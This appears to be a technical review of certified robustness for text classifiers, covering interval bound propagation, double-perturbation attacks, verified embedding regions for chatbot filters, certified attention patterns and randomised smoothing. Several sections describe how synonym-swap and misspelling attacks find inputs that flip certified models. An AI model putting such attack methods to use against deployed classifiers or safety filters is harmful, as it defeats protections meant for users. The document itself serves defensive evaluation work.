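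Other examples are harder to excuse. In a review that calls a director's first feature a well-acted drama, the search changed only her surname, from Birot to Benoit. The certified CNN then gave different answers for "overly well-acted" and "extraordinarily well-acted", although it had called both versions of the original positive. (The two phrases aren't really synonyms either, but the surname shouldn't matter.)

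The model is also rarely confident at these neighbours. In the paper's 14 sample results for the certified CNN, no answer at a vulnerable neighbour has a probability above 66%, and no swap moves the probability of "positive" by more than 23 points. For the LSTM with ordinary training, replacing "old" with "longtime" in "the movie is just a pretty old monster" moves that probability by 88 points, from 6% to 94%. These are selected examples from two different kinds of network, so they are weak evidence, but they fit what certified training is meant to do. Certified training makes the effect of a synonym smaller without removing it, and a small effect can still change the answer when the rest of the sentence puts the score close to the boundary.

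### The certificates remain true

None of these flips contradicts a certificate. The verifier certifies "good film" as positive for the toy model from the first section, with static numbers and a bias of −0.3. Suppose that the word "flop" has the number −0.4 and no substitutes. "Good flop" scores 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.2, and "decent flop" scores −0.2, so "good flop" is a vulnerable neighbour of the certified sentence "good film". If the verifier runs on "good flop", it computes a score interval of [−0.2, 0.2] and issues no certificate.

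The verifier must also fail to certify every vulnerable neighbour in the experiment if the neighbour's perturbation set includes the swap, because a sound verifier can't prove that an answer never changes when the swap changes it. The set might not include the swap, since Jia and colleagues and Xu and colleagues check each substitute with a language model, which could reject a swap like "deepest" in the new context. The verifier might then certify the neighbour, and that certificate would also be true because it would not cover the swap.

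In the terms used earlier, this is a case of no coverage, not invalid reuse. Contextual embeddings are not the cause, because three of the four certified models use static GloVe vectors. Even if a developer could bound BERT's vectors in new sentences, the certificates would still cover only $S(x)$.

Second-order robustness may also be impossible for any useful classifier. In the toy model, replacing "good" with "decent" lowers the score by 0.4, which flips the answer whenever the bias and the other words add up to a number between −0.9 and −0.5. To prevent such flips in every sentence, the model would have to give the same number to both words in every pair of listed synonyms. In the unfiltered lists, chains of synonyms connect "good" with "terrible", so the model would have to give those two words the same number too.

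### What certified accuracy measures

*Double Perturbation* reports how often its search found a vulnerable neighbour across all 872 sentences, whether or not a verifier could certify them, but it doesn't report certified accuracy for its models. The search failed for 4.0% of the sentences on the certified CNN, so sentences without a vulnerable neighbour can account for at most 4.0 percentage points of that network's certified accuracy. The limit is 3.8 points for the transformer and 22.5 for the LSTM.

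The three-layer transformer tested in *Double Perturbation* may have had quite low certified accuracy. The genetic search changed its answer on 56% of the sentences tried, replacing an average of 2.8 words. No search restricted to the certified synonyms can change the answer on a certified sentence, so either the search used words outside the certified lists or the model had certificates for fewer than half of those sentences. By comparison, Xu and colleagues certified 77.4% of SST-2 test sentences for a one-layer transformer against up to six substitutions, and that model had 78.5% accuracy on unaltered text. The genetic search succeeded on 23% to 28% of sentences for the other certified models, which would be consistent with certified accuracies between 70% and 80%.

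A model can have a certificate for three quarters of its test sentences and a vulnerable neighbour for nearly all of them because each test sentence is a single draw, while the search can try many neighbours. If the word to be swapped is held fixed in a 20-word sentence, and each of the other 19 positions has up to 20 candidates, the sentence has as many as 380 neighbours that differ by one word. If 1% of such neighbours were vulnerable, independently of each other, the chance that at least one was would be $1 - 0.99^{380}$, or about 98%. Real neighbours are not independent, but the calculation shows how rare failures could produce rates like those in the table.

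Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also ran a random search, which replaced up to six words without using the model's scores. It found vulnerable neighbours for 22.3% of the sentences on the certified CNN and 25.1% on the certified transformer, compared with about 96% for the beam search. Random search therefore usually misses the vulnerable neighbours, but an attacker who can see the model's scores can find them quickly. The beam search took 2.6 seconds per sentence on the certified transformer.

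If the test sentences are random draws from some source, certified accuracy is a sound estimate of the chance that the model will classify a new sentence from that source correctly and the verifier will certify it. For a certified accuracy of 77% measured on 872 sentences, the usual 95% margin of error is about three points. The estimate does not apply to sentences that somebody has chosen, and an attacker who can write the whole text, rather than only swap synonyms in someone else's, can choose a sentence without a certificate. Running the verifier on each incoming sentence would at least show that the certificate is missing.

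A developer could also measure certified accuracy over the neighbours, which would show how common the failures are, not just whether one exists. *Double Perturbation* averages over neighbours in a separate experiment on gender bias, but without certificates. Only two sentences in its filtered test set contained "actor". Replacing the word with "actress" made an LSTM's predictions slightly more negative on average for those two sentences, but more positive on average over 141,780 of their neighbours.

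### Certified accuracy on other data

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) had earlier run a similar experiment on image classifiers in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*. They slightly lowered the contrast of MNIST digits and added a faint grey background, then attacked networks that had undergone certified training. One network's accuracy was 97.5% on the original images and 97.4% on the altered ones, but the attack's success rate rose from 2.15% to 86.35%.

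They explain this by the distance of the altered images from the training data, since certified training tightens the bounds only at training examples. A simpler explanation is that much of the rise may come from adding two permitted changes together, which no certificate for the original image covers. On a scale where black and white are 1 apart, the alteration had already changed the black background by 0.1, and the attack could change each pixel by up to another 0.1, so an attacked image could be 0.2 away from the original. The success rate was lower for smaller alterations, at 5.55% when the largest change to a pixel was 0.025 and 28.5% or 30.1% when it was 0.05.

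*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) measured the drop more directly by computing new certificates for corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. It used randomised smoothing, which certifies the majority vote of a model over many random changes to an input. Under fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness or contrast, the average certified radius fell by up to 54%, counting misclassified images as zero. Noise and pixelation reduced it much less. The drop is smaller when averaged over all kinds of corruption. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports that a standard smoothed classifier's average radius fell from 0.392 at the lowest severity to 0.298 at the highest, or by about a quarter. The certificates in both studies hold for the corrupted images, but they cover smaller regions on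 average.

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, 2022) instead proves a lower bound on a model's accuracy across every data distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the original. The guarantee extends to new data if the shift stays within that distance, but it covers average accuracy over many inputs and doesn't certify the answer on any particular one. The paper applies the method to images.

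For text, there seems to be no published replication of *Double Perturbation* on certified models, and no test that trains a certified classifier on one dataset and certifies it on another with the same task. *CERT-ED* (2024) reports certified accuracy on five text datasets, but trains on each one separately. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) comes closest. It certifies the same language model, without fine-tuning, on SST-2 and on AG News, which contains news articles sorted by topic. Sentiment and topic are different tasks, so a difference in certified accuracy could come from either the task or the text. Newer work on certified word substitution, including *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and the 2026 paper by Bouri and colleagues, still defines robustness only for the synonym versions of a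 given sentence.

A developer could run the missing test by training a sentiment classifier on SST-2 with IBP and then, without changing its weights, running the verifier on Yelp reviews, which have the same two labels. This would take little compute for the small models, which IBP can check in seconds.

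## Certifying regions built from many sentences

A certificate for a whole region of embedding space also covers unseen sentences whose embeddings fall inside it. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) presented a tool that builds such regions from example sentences. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) then measured how many other sentences fall inside them.

### A frozen encoder and a small classifier

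A pretrained sentence encoder turns each sentence into one vector, and a small classifier assigns that vector to one of two classes. Training changes only the classifier, so a given sentence always gets the same vector. The verifier works only on the classifier, because a pretrained transformer such as BERT is too large for it to handle.

The main experiments used a small BERT-style encoder with 22 million weights. It produces 384 numbers per sentence, which the tool reduces to 30 by keeping the directions in which the sentences differ most. The classifier has about 4,200 weights and one hidden layer of 128 neurons, so the bounds pass through very few layers.

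Casadio and colleagues intend the classifier as a filter in front of a chatbot. On the R-U-A-Robot dataset, it has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because some laws require a truthful answer. The dataset has 6,800 sentences, half of them positive if 680 ambiguous ones are counted as positive, as the researchers do. The other dataset, Medical, has 2,917 queries, including 1,417 medical questions that a chatbot should perhaps not answer. For both filters, missing a positive sentence is worse than a false alarm, so the researchers verify only regions around positive sentences.

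### Drawing the regions

The simplest region is a ball around one sentence's vector. Casadio and colleagues measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate, which makes the ball a cube. They tried a small cube, where each of the 30 coordinates can change by up to 0.005, and a large one, where the limit is 0.05.

To build a semantic box, the tool edits a sentence in several ways, encodes every version, and draws the smallest box around the resulting vectors. For one kind of box on R-U-A-Robot, it deletes, repeats or reorders words, negates the sentence, or changes a verb's tense or number. For Medical, a language model called Polyjuice rewrites the whole sentence. The sides of these boxes are about as long on average as those of the large cube, but each box is long in the directions where the versions differ and thin in the others.

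Boxes fit badly around a long diagonal cluster. Jia and colleagues solved this problem for static vectors with a learned layer. The tool rotates the data so that the cluster's main directions line up with the coordinate axes.

At the other extreme, a single box can hold all the positive training sentences. Such a box also contains negative sentences, so the tool shrinks it to exclude them. For each one, it moves a face of the box just past that sentence, choosing the face that cuts off the fewest positive sentences. The gap between the moved face and the sentence is far smaller than a computer's rounding error, so the last negative sentence removed is still practically on the box's surface. A classifier that correctly labels this sentence negative will also label nearby points inside the box negative, so no sound verifier can certify that the whole box is positive. The researchers also tried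 splitting the positive sentences into 50 to 250 clusters, with a shrunken box around each.

Training the classifier on the worst point found in each region can make the regions easier to prove. The search for that point follows the gradient of the loss and moves back into the region whenever a step leaves it. This training makes errors inside the region rarer but doesn't prove there are none, so the verifier still has to check the result.

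### Verifiability and generalisability

Suppose there are $l$ regions $S_1, \dots, S_l$ and a set $V$ of vectors of other sentences. Casadio and colleagues define

$$\text{verifiability} = \frac{\text{number of regions proved}}{l}, \qquad \text{generalisability} = \frac{|V \cap (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_l)|}{|V|}.$$

The second measure does not involve the classifier, so a region can count toward it even without a proof. The researchers built $V$ by generating new edits of the positive sentences, 144,500 for R-U-A-Robot and 11,209 for Medical.

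The table compares the regions. ERAN is a verifier that propagates bounds, whereas Marabou can also split the problem into cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample. Each pair of numbers gives the percentage of regions proved, first for a classifier with ordinary training and then for the best robustly trained classifier. A dash means that Casadio and colleagues do not report a result.

| Dataset and region | Edited sentences inside | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou |
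|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot, small cubes | 1.95% | 88.7 / 98.2 | – |
| R-U-A-Robot, large cubes | 38.5% | 0.0 / 0.1 | 1.8 / 18.5 |
| R-U-A-Robot, boxes from word edits | 47.7% | 1.8 / 10.8 | 11.7 / 45.1 |
| R-U-A-Robot, one shrunken box | 50.9% | 0.0 / 0.0 | – |
| Medical, small cubes | 0.09% | 97.9 / 99.6 | – |
| Medical, large cubes | 28.5% | 5.0 / 8.7 | 38.0 / 62.6 |
| Medical, boxes from rewrites | 28.7% | 50.1 / 59.8 | 61.6 / 82.2 |
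| Medical, one shrunken box | 37.1% | 0.0 / 0.0 | – |

Small cubes are easy to verify but contain few sentences. On the Medical dataset, they contain 10 of the 11,209 edited sentences. Images don't have this problem to the same degree, because every point near an image is another image, while few points near a sentence's vector correspond to any sentence. In their earlier paper, Casadio and colleagues called proofs for small balls "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Larger regions contain more sentences, but they are harder to verify and more likely to include sentences with the wrong meaning. ERAN verified at most 6% of the clustered boxes in any setting.

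Semantic boxes improve on the large cubes, mainly because the verifier can prove more of them. On the Medical dataset, the boxes and cubes contain almost the same share of edited sentences (28.7% and 28.5%), but after robust training, Marabou proved 82.2% of the boxes and 62.6% of the cubes.

Users care about the share of sentences that fall inside regions the verifier has proved. If those regions contain a typical share of the edited sentences, this is roughly the share of regions proved multiplied by the share of edited sentences inside any region. On R-U-A-Robot, that gives about 2% for the small cubes, 7% for the large cubes and 22% for the boxes. On Medical, it gives 0.1%, 18% and 24%. The estimate is crude, since regions can overlap and the proved ones may be smaller than average, but it shows that the headline figure of 47.7% overstates how many sentences have a guarantee.

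Much of the gain comes from robust training, which trains the classifier against the worst points in the boxes. Adding edited sentences to the training data worked less well, and on Medical it did harm. Marabou verified 61.6% of the Medical boxes for the ordinary classifier, 38.2% for one trained with added Polyjuice rewrites, and 82.2% for one trained robustly. A classifier can fit a handful of rewrites and still make mistakes elsewhere in the box.

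The result also depends on the verifier, even for such a small network. For the same Medical classifier and boxes, ERAN proved 57.4%, Marabou 82.2%, and αβ-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN that also splits the problem into cases, 88.4%. All three are meant to be sound, so at least 31 points of ERAN's shortfall come from loose bounds rather than real errors in the boxes. The researchers used this pipeline to build the safeNLP benchmark from both datasets, and it is still part of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

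### How new the sentences are

Many of the edited sentences that Casadio and colleagues call unseen may be the same ones the tool used to build the boxes. Each word-edit box for R-U-A-Robot contains the original sentence and six edits of it, and the test edits include the same six types. Some of these types, such as changing a verb's tense, have only one possible result for most sentences. Deleting a random word from a short question will also often give the same result twice.

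An eighth vector from the same source as the seven in the box stays inside on a given coordinate with probability 6/8, by the earlier argument about stored boxes. If the 30 coordinates were independent, it would lie inside on all of them with probability $0.75^{30}$, or about 0.02%. Real coordinates are not fully independent, and a sentence can also land in a box that belongs to a similar question, but 47.7% is still hard to explain without many repeated sentences or many overlapping boxes.

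In a later experiment, the sentences used to build the boxes and those used to test them overlap almost completely. The researchers built boxes from typing errors, word edits and paraphrases by Vicuna, a language model, then counted how many edited sentences fell inside the boxes that Marabou had verified. The count covered 44,013 sentences for R-U-A-Robot and 15,530 for Medical, the same as the number of edits generated to build the boxes. These were therefore apparently the same sentences, and each would lie inside its own box because the box was built to contain it.

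The results fit this explanation. For the robustly trained classifier, Marabou verified 70.6% of the Medical boxes, which contained 70.1% of the sentences. On R-U-A-Robot, it verified 15.9% of the boxes, which contained 19.0% of the sentences. Generalisability here is therefore nearly the same measure as verifiability, except that it counts sentences instead of boxes.

The researchers repeated the experiment after removing edits whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original. Marabou then verified 73.5% of the Medical boxes and 21.9% of the R-U-A-Robot boxes. Generalisability rose to 70.6% and 21.7%. This surprised the researchers, because smaller boxes should contain fewer sentences. They suggest that the filtered boxes fit the meaning better. A simpler explanation is that Marabou verified more boxes, each still containing most of its edits.

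A better test would use questions that people wrote independently. Both datasets have test sentences that the boxes were not meant to include, so a developer could encode these and count how many fall inside a proved box. Casadio and colleagues do not report this count, though they acknowledge that medical queries exist outside both the dataset and the proved regions. Without that count, the experiments show that the regions can cover small edits of known sentences but provide little evidence about new ones.

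### The embedding gap

The certificate covers vectors, but the user needs a guarantee about sentences. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. Most vectors in a region don't correspond to any sentence, and the encoder may also place a sentence with a different meaning inside the region, where the classifier is guaranteed to give it the wrong label.

In one of their examples, the original sentence is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If a box contains the vectors for both sentences, the filter must flag both to be certified on that box. The proof is correct for every vector in the box, but the developer has specified the wrong property to prove.

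To measure the gap, the researchers count the proved boxes that contain at least one edited negative sentence, and they call the resulting share the embedding error. It was zero on Medical and at most 0.09% on R-U-A-Robot, or 3 boxes out of 3,400. But the 3,400 includes boxes that Marabou failed to prove. Out of the about 744 boxes it proved, the share is 0.4%, which is still small.

The measure misses some of the problem, however. The verifier cannot prove a box that contains a negative sentence the classifier labels correctly, so if the classifier is accurate, most boxes that mix the two classes are never counted. The measure also leaves out edits that changed the meaning of positive sentences, such as Vicuna's question about enjoying conversation, because it covers only edits of negative ones.

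These changes of meaning are fairly common. Two annotators judged 50 Vicuna paraphrases of R-U-A-Robot sentences and marked the label as wrong for 20% and 24% of them. For Medical paraphrases, they marked 4% and 0% as wrong, although one annotator was unsure about another 26%. The annotators agreed poorly on which labels were wrong, so these estimates are rough, but the R-U-A-Robot rates are still far above 0.4%.

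In a filter meant to be cautious, a harmless question inside a proved box only causes a false alarm. Wrongly including a message would be dangerous if a developer used proved regions to decide which messages are safe.

When only positive regions are verified, a classifier can also score better by labelling too many sentences positive. In the extreme case, which Cullen and colleagues describe, it labels every sentence positive and is useless. Robust training on R-U-A-Robot made the classifier label more questions positive. In the experiment with Vicuna's paraphrases, it raised the share of positive test questions that the classifier caught from 91.3% to 98.6%, but lowered the share of its positive labels that were correct from 95.7% to 85.0%. With a larger encoder of 2.7 billion weights, only 60.2% of positive labels were correct. If the test set is as evenly divided as the full dataset, that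 classifier labelled about two thirds of the negative questions positive.

The larger encoder didn't make verification easier either. After the dissimilar edits were removed, Marabou proved 11.6% of the R-U-A-Robot boxes and 24.9% of the Medical boxes for the robustly trained classifier with the larger encoder, compared with 21.9% and 73.5% with the small one.

### Certified paraphrase sets for BERT-tiny

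One way to avoid the unverified encoder is to build a region around several paraphrases at the transformer's input and verify the transformer itself. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* for the first attention layer of BERT-tiny, a pretrained model that represents each token with 128 numbers and has two attention heads per layer. They certified how each head distributes its attention, not what the model answers.

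Interpretability researchers often run a transformer on one sentence and observe which tokens a head attends to. To test whether the pattern holds across a set of inputs, Zhang and colleagues check three properties. The same token must receive the most attention, a chosen group of tokens must receive at least a given share of the attention, and the spread of attention, measured by its entropy, must stay within computed limits.

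For the paraphrases, they take five sentences with the same number of tokens. Let $x^{(i)}$ be the token vectors of sentence $i$ laid end to end, and $\bar{x}$ the average of all five. The region is

$$Z = \Bigl\{\bar{x} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\alpha_i\,(x^{(i)} - \bar{x}) \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1\Bigr\}.$$

Setting one $\alpha_i$ to 1 and the others to 0 gives sentence $i$, and other values give the weighted averages of the five. The same coefficients apply at every position, so the vectors of different words vary together. For a set containing only "good film" and "decent movie", the region is the line segment between them, which does not contain "good movie", although a box around the two sentences would.

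The verifier represents this region as a constrained polynomial zonotope, which extends DeepT's zonotopes by allowing products of coefficients and equations that the coefficients must satisfy. The verifier can therefore represent the product of a query and a key exactly, as a polynomial in the coefficients. In the earlier example, the query $2+t$ and key $2-t$ have the product $4-t^2$. Since $t^2$ lies between 0 and 1, the verifier gets the exact range [3, 4], whereas the two planes of Shi and colleagues gave [3, 7].

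The softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the verifier can check which token gets the most attention by comparing these polynomials. For the other two properties, it also uses the fact that the attention weights sum to 1. For example, if three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4], the separate limits allow the first two to be equal. But the lower limits already sum to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is 0.2 larger than the second.

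Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of five paraphrases, or 15 sentences in all. They first used a ball that lets every coordinate of every token vector move by 0.002. Both heads did as well as the measures allow on all three properties, so the results could not separate them. A change of this size is only about 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the ball contains no other sentence. The paraphrase sets spread up to 3,500 times as far, and the heads then gave different results:

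| Property | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Most-attended token stays the same | 43–57% | 0–57% |
| Chosen tokens keep at least 20% of the attention | 71% | 14–71% |
| Width of the certified entropy range | about 0.68 | 0.88–1.41 |

Each range covers the three paraphrase sets. The first two rows give the percentage of cases certified. A narrower entropy range means a more stable head. All the percentages are close to multiples of one seventh, which suggests that each set had seven token positions to check. If so, the comparison uses only 21 positions per head. A failure to certify doesn't prove that the pattern changes, since the region contains many points that no sentence produces.

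Balls are sometimes more informative than this. Zhang and colleagues examined two heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had described as detecting repeated words. The verifier certified that the most-attended token stays the same within a ball of size 0.0005 on all 60 prompts for one head, but on only one prompt for the other.

The BERT-tiny certificates cover some paraphrases that nobody listed. If a set contains "good film", "good movie" and "decent film", it also covers "decent movie", because each input vector depends only on the word and its position, so the vectors for "decent movie" equal those of the second sentence plus the third minus the first. A paraphrase with a word that none of the five listed sentences has in that position will almost certainly lie outside the set, because five sentences span at most four independent directions, while seven tokens with 128 numbers each have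 896 coordinates. The set can't contain paraphrases of a different length. The main results don't include a test on a sixth paraphrase.

Extending the method to the model's answer weakens the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues report certified answers for 95% of their BERT-tiny tests with the 0.002 ball. Beyond the first layer, however, the verifier has to bound the error of a linear approximation, and the reported results use an estimate from sampled points multiplied by a safety factor. Sampling can miss the worst point. A strong search found no counterexample in 450 tests across BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that the bounds are sound. The method also has an error bound that needs no sampling, but on a small test transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.

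## Randomised smoothing for pretrained models

Randomised smoothing can give a valid guarantee from random samples because it certifies a vote among the model's answers rather than the model itself. The model classifies many randomly altered copies of a text, and the most common answer becomes the output. The verifier then proves that no permitted change to the text can alter this output. The proof treats the model as a black box, so it works for a network of any depth. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) used this approach to certify a BERT-based classifier against synonym substitution.

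### Random synonyms and a vote

Ye and colleagues give every word $x$ two lists. The attacker's list $S_x$ contains $x$ and its synonyms, defined as the words whose adjusted GloVe vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that of $x$. The attacker may replace every word in the text at once.

The sampling list $P_x$ supplies the words for the random copies. To build it, the researchers collect the synonyms of $x$, the synonyms of those words, and so on, then keep the 100 words closest to $x$. If there are fewer than 100, they keep them all.

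To make a copy $Z$ of a text $X$, the classifier replaces each word with a random draw from its sampling list, which includes the word itself. If $f$ is the model, the share of copies that it puts in class $c$ is

$$g(X,c) = P\bigl(f(Z) = c\bigr),$$

and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest share.

### How far a substitution can move the vote

When an attacker replaces "good" with "decent", the copies draw from the sampling list of "decent" instead. If the two lists have the same length and share 90% of their words, then 90% of the possible copies stay the same, and so do the model's answers on them. Only the other 10% can affect the vote. The worst case for a word is the synonym whose list overlaps least with its own:

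$$q_x = \min_{x' \in S_x} \frac{|P_x \cap P_{x'}|}{|P_x|}.$$

The overlaps of the separate words multiply, so for a text of $L$ words the vote shares satisfy

$$|g(X',c) - g(X,c)| \le q_X, \qquad q_X = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{L} q_{x_i},$$

for every version $X'$ that the attacker can write. At worst, the attacker lowers the winning class $y$ by $q_X$ and raises the runner-up $y_B$ by the same amount. The text therefore has a certificate if

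$$g(X,y) - g(X,y_B) - 2q_X > 0.$$

Suppose the text is "good film", the classes are positive and negative, and the sampling list of "good" has 20 words. It shares 19 of them with the list of "nice" and 18 with the list of "decent". "Film" and "movie" belong to a small group of synonyms that all have the same list. The lowest overlaps are 0.9 and 1, so $q_X = 0.1$. If the model classifies 80% of the copies as positive, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the vote is safe. In the worst case for "decent film", the two words lost from the list always led to a positive classification and the two new ones always lead to a negative one. The positive share would then fall to 70%, which is still a majority.

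A long text has too many possible copies to try, so the verifier estimates the shares from $n$ random ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true margin is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta) + \log|\mathcal{Y}|}{2n}}$$

below the estimated margin, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes. Ye and colleagues used 5,000 copies and $\delta = 0.01$, which gives 0.046 for two classes. If 4,000 of the copies of "good film" are positive, the margin after this deduction is 0.354 and the verifier issues a certificate. With 3,050 positive copies, the estimated margin is 0.02, too small to rule out sampling luck, so there is no certificate.

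Even a unanimous vote has a margin of only $1 - 2q_X$, so a certificate requires $q_X$ to be below one half. A text with 35 words whose overlap is 0.98 fails this condition, because $0.98^{35}$ is about 0.49, which makes $q_X$ about 0.51. IMDB reviews average more than 200 words, and the attacker may change all of them. Certificates are possible there only if most words have an overlap of exactly 1, because they have no synonyms or their group fits within the 100 words. Swapping words inside such a group doesn't change the vote, since all its members produce the same random copies.

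### How much of the gain comes from BERT

On 1,250 IMDB reviews, the smoothed BERT classifier reached 87.35% certified accuracy. BERT with ordinary training had 91% accuracy on unaltered reviews but only 20.1% under a synonym attack called TextFooler. The best IBP result in the same comparison was 79.74%, from a convolutional network trained with the method of Jia and colleagues.

When Ye and colleagues smoothed a convolutional network instead of BERT, certified accuracy was 81.16%, only 1.4 points above IBP. With 1,250 reviews, a difference of that size could be due to chance. Most of smoothing's lead over IBP therefore comes from being able to use BERT. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned only its top layer. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, smoothing helped the convolutional network more, but certified accuracy was still low, at 24.92% with smoothing and 14.00% with IBP.

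Longer sampling lists allow a larger share of correct answers to be certified, but they reduce accuracy. With 20 words per list, the smoothed convolutional network classified 88.47% of IMDB reviews correctly, but only 65.58% had certificates because the lists overlapped too little. With 1,000 words, nearly every correct answer had a certificate (65.13% of reviews), but the copies were so garbled that accuracy fell to 67.54%. A length of 100 gave the best certified accuracy.

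The attacker's synonym list matters as much. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reran the method on BERT with the larger lists of Jia and colleagues and certified 69.20% of IMDB reviews, 18 points fewer than Ye and colleagues had. With the same lists, IBP on a small network certified about as many IMDB reviews, and on Yelp it certified more than smoothed BERT, 83.81% against 80.63%. The paper's explanation is that the sampling lists link unrelated words, which is plausible for lists built from chains of synonyms. The rerun also used 99.9% confidence instead of 99%, which may explain a little of the drop.

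### Why contextual embeddings cause no difficulty

The verifier computes the overlap $q_x$ by counting words in two lists, which it can do before running BERT. BERT then computes new contextual embeddings for each copy, using the context created by that copy's random words, and the verifier uses only the resulting label. The certificate doesn't require an interval that contains those embeddings, so it avoids the risk of such an interval being wrong in a new sentence.

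The overlaps have the same role as the box around a static word vector in IBP. They depend only on the word, so a developer can compute them once for the whole vocabulary and use them in any text. The vote shares apply to only one text, so to certify "hardly a good film" after "good film", the verifier can reuse the overlaps but needs 5,000 new copies.

Ignoring the inside of the model can also make the bound too pessimistic. Ye and colleagues prove that their bound is the tightest possible for a verifier that uses only the vote shares of the top two classes on the original text. For any such shares, there is some model whose vote shifts by the full amount the bound allows. BERT may be much steadier than that model, but proving a tighter bound would require more information about BERT.

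### Hiding words instead of replacing them

The certificates of Ye and colleagues assume that the attacker uses the defender's synonym list. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, removed this assumption by hiding a random share of the words in each copy. Their model, RoBERTa, is a close relative of BERT and handles the gaps fairly well because it learned to fill in hidden words during pretraining. The certificate covers any change to up to $d$ words, including misspellings, but not the addition or removal of words.

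If none of the changed words is visible in a copy, the model sees the same thing as it would for the original text. For a text of $h$ words with $k$ of them visible, the chance that at least one changed word shows is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}.$$

The winning share of the vote can fall by at most $\Delta$. In a 40-word news item with four visible words and five changed words, $\Delta$ is 0.43, so the winning share must start above 93% to guarantee that it stays above one half.

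Zeng and colleagues tighten this bound by noting that an attacker can only take away copies that voted for the winning class. They multiply $\Delta$ by $\beta$, the winning class's share of the vote among copies that show at least one changed word. The theorem is correct, but $\beta$ depends on which words the attacker picks. The experiments replace it with the overall vote share, even though an attacker can pick the words that matter most.

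For example, suppose a ten-word review contains "love" and each copy shows three of the words. The model calls 75% of the copies positive, including all of the 30% that show "love". The approximate test gives 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.525, which is above 0.5, so it certifies the review against one changed word. But if "love" is changed to "l0ve" and the model calls every copy that shows the misspelling negative, the positive share drops to 45% and the prediction becomes negative. With the correct $\beta$ of 1, the test would have given 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45, which is too low to certify the review.

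The paper reports a median certificate of five words on AG News, where accuracy was 91.1%, and two words on SST-2. These medians are probably one word too high, even if we accept the approximation. When half the words or fewer are hidden, a single changed word stays visible in at least half the copies, so no vote can pass the approximate test. Yet the paper lists a median of one word on AG News with 40% of the words hidden, and on SST-2 with 20% hidden. The printed algorithm appears to count upwards and return the first number of changes that fails, which would explain the extra word. *MaskPure* (2024), which follows a similar procedure, also lists a median of one word with 10% hidden.

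On SST-2, hiding words also lowers accuracy, from 92.4% with 30% of the words hidden to 81.4% with 80% hidden. At 90%, the classifier does no better than guessing. The sentiment of a short sentence often depends on one word, and most copies hide that word at the 90% rate.

### Noise on a learned vector

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* adds its noise to a vector instead of the words. A small convolutional encoder turns the text into a vector $s(x)$, to which the method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A second small network passes the result to BERT. If the winning class has a share $p$ above one half, its majority is safe for any shift of the vector shorter than

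$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The verifier must also bound how far synonym substitutions can move the vector, which it does by running IBP through the encoder alone. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and IBP limits the shift to 1.2. A 95% vote gives a certificate because $R = 1.64$ exceeds that limit, but an 85% vote gives only $R = 1.04$, which is too small. Training pushes the IBP limit below $R$, and the choice of $\sigma$ then hardly matters. Certified accuracy on Yelp stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% as $\sigma$ went from 0.5 to 4, probably because the encoder can rescale its vectors to suit the noise.

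With the larger synonym lists, this method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, about seven and ten points more than random synonyms did on BERT. It is less convenient than a black-box method because the developer has to train new layers in front of BERT. The interval step relies on static word vectors at the encoder's input, and the verifier repeats this step for each sentence.

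### Insertions, deletions and new word order

The perturbation sets of all these methods exclude texts with even one inserted word. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) was the first to smooth text classifiers against reordering, insertion and deletion as well as substitution. It describes each operation as a rearrangement of positions combined with a change to the word vectors. For substitution, it uses noise that favours close synonyms over distant ones. It shuffles positions for reordering, adds Gaussian noise to the vectors for insertion, and sets random vectors to zero for deletion. Certified accuracy averaged 81.7% over LSTM and BERT classifiers on three datasets.

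These certificates apply only when the word vectors move no more than a limited distance. The paper also allows BERT as the embedding layer. If the noise is added to BERT's contextual embeddings, replacing one word can move every vector in the sentence, and the verifier would have to bound that movement before applying the certificate to a real substitution.

The guarantee is also narrower than the list of operations suggests. According to *CERT-ED*, it covers only some of the texts within a given number of edits. For any text longer than two words, it cannot guarantee against even one arbitrary edit.

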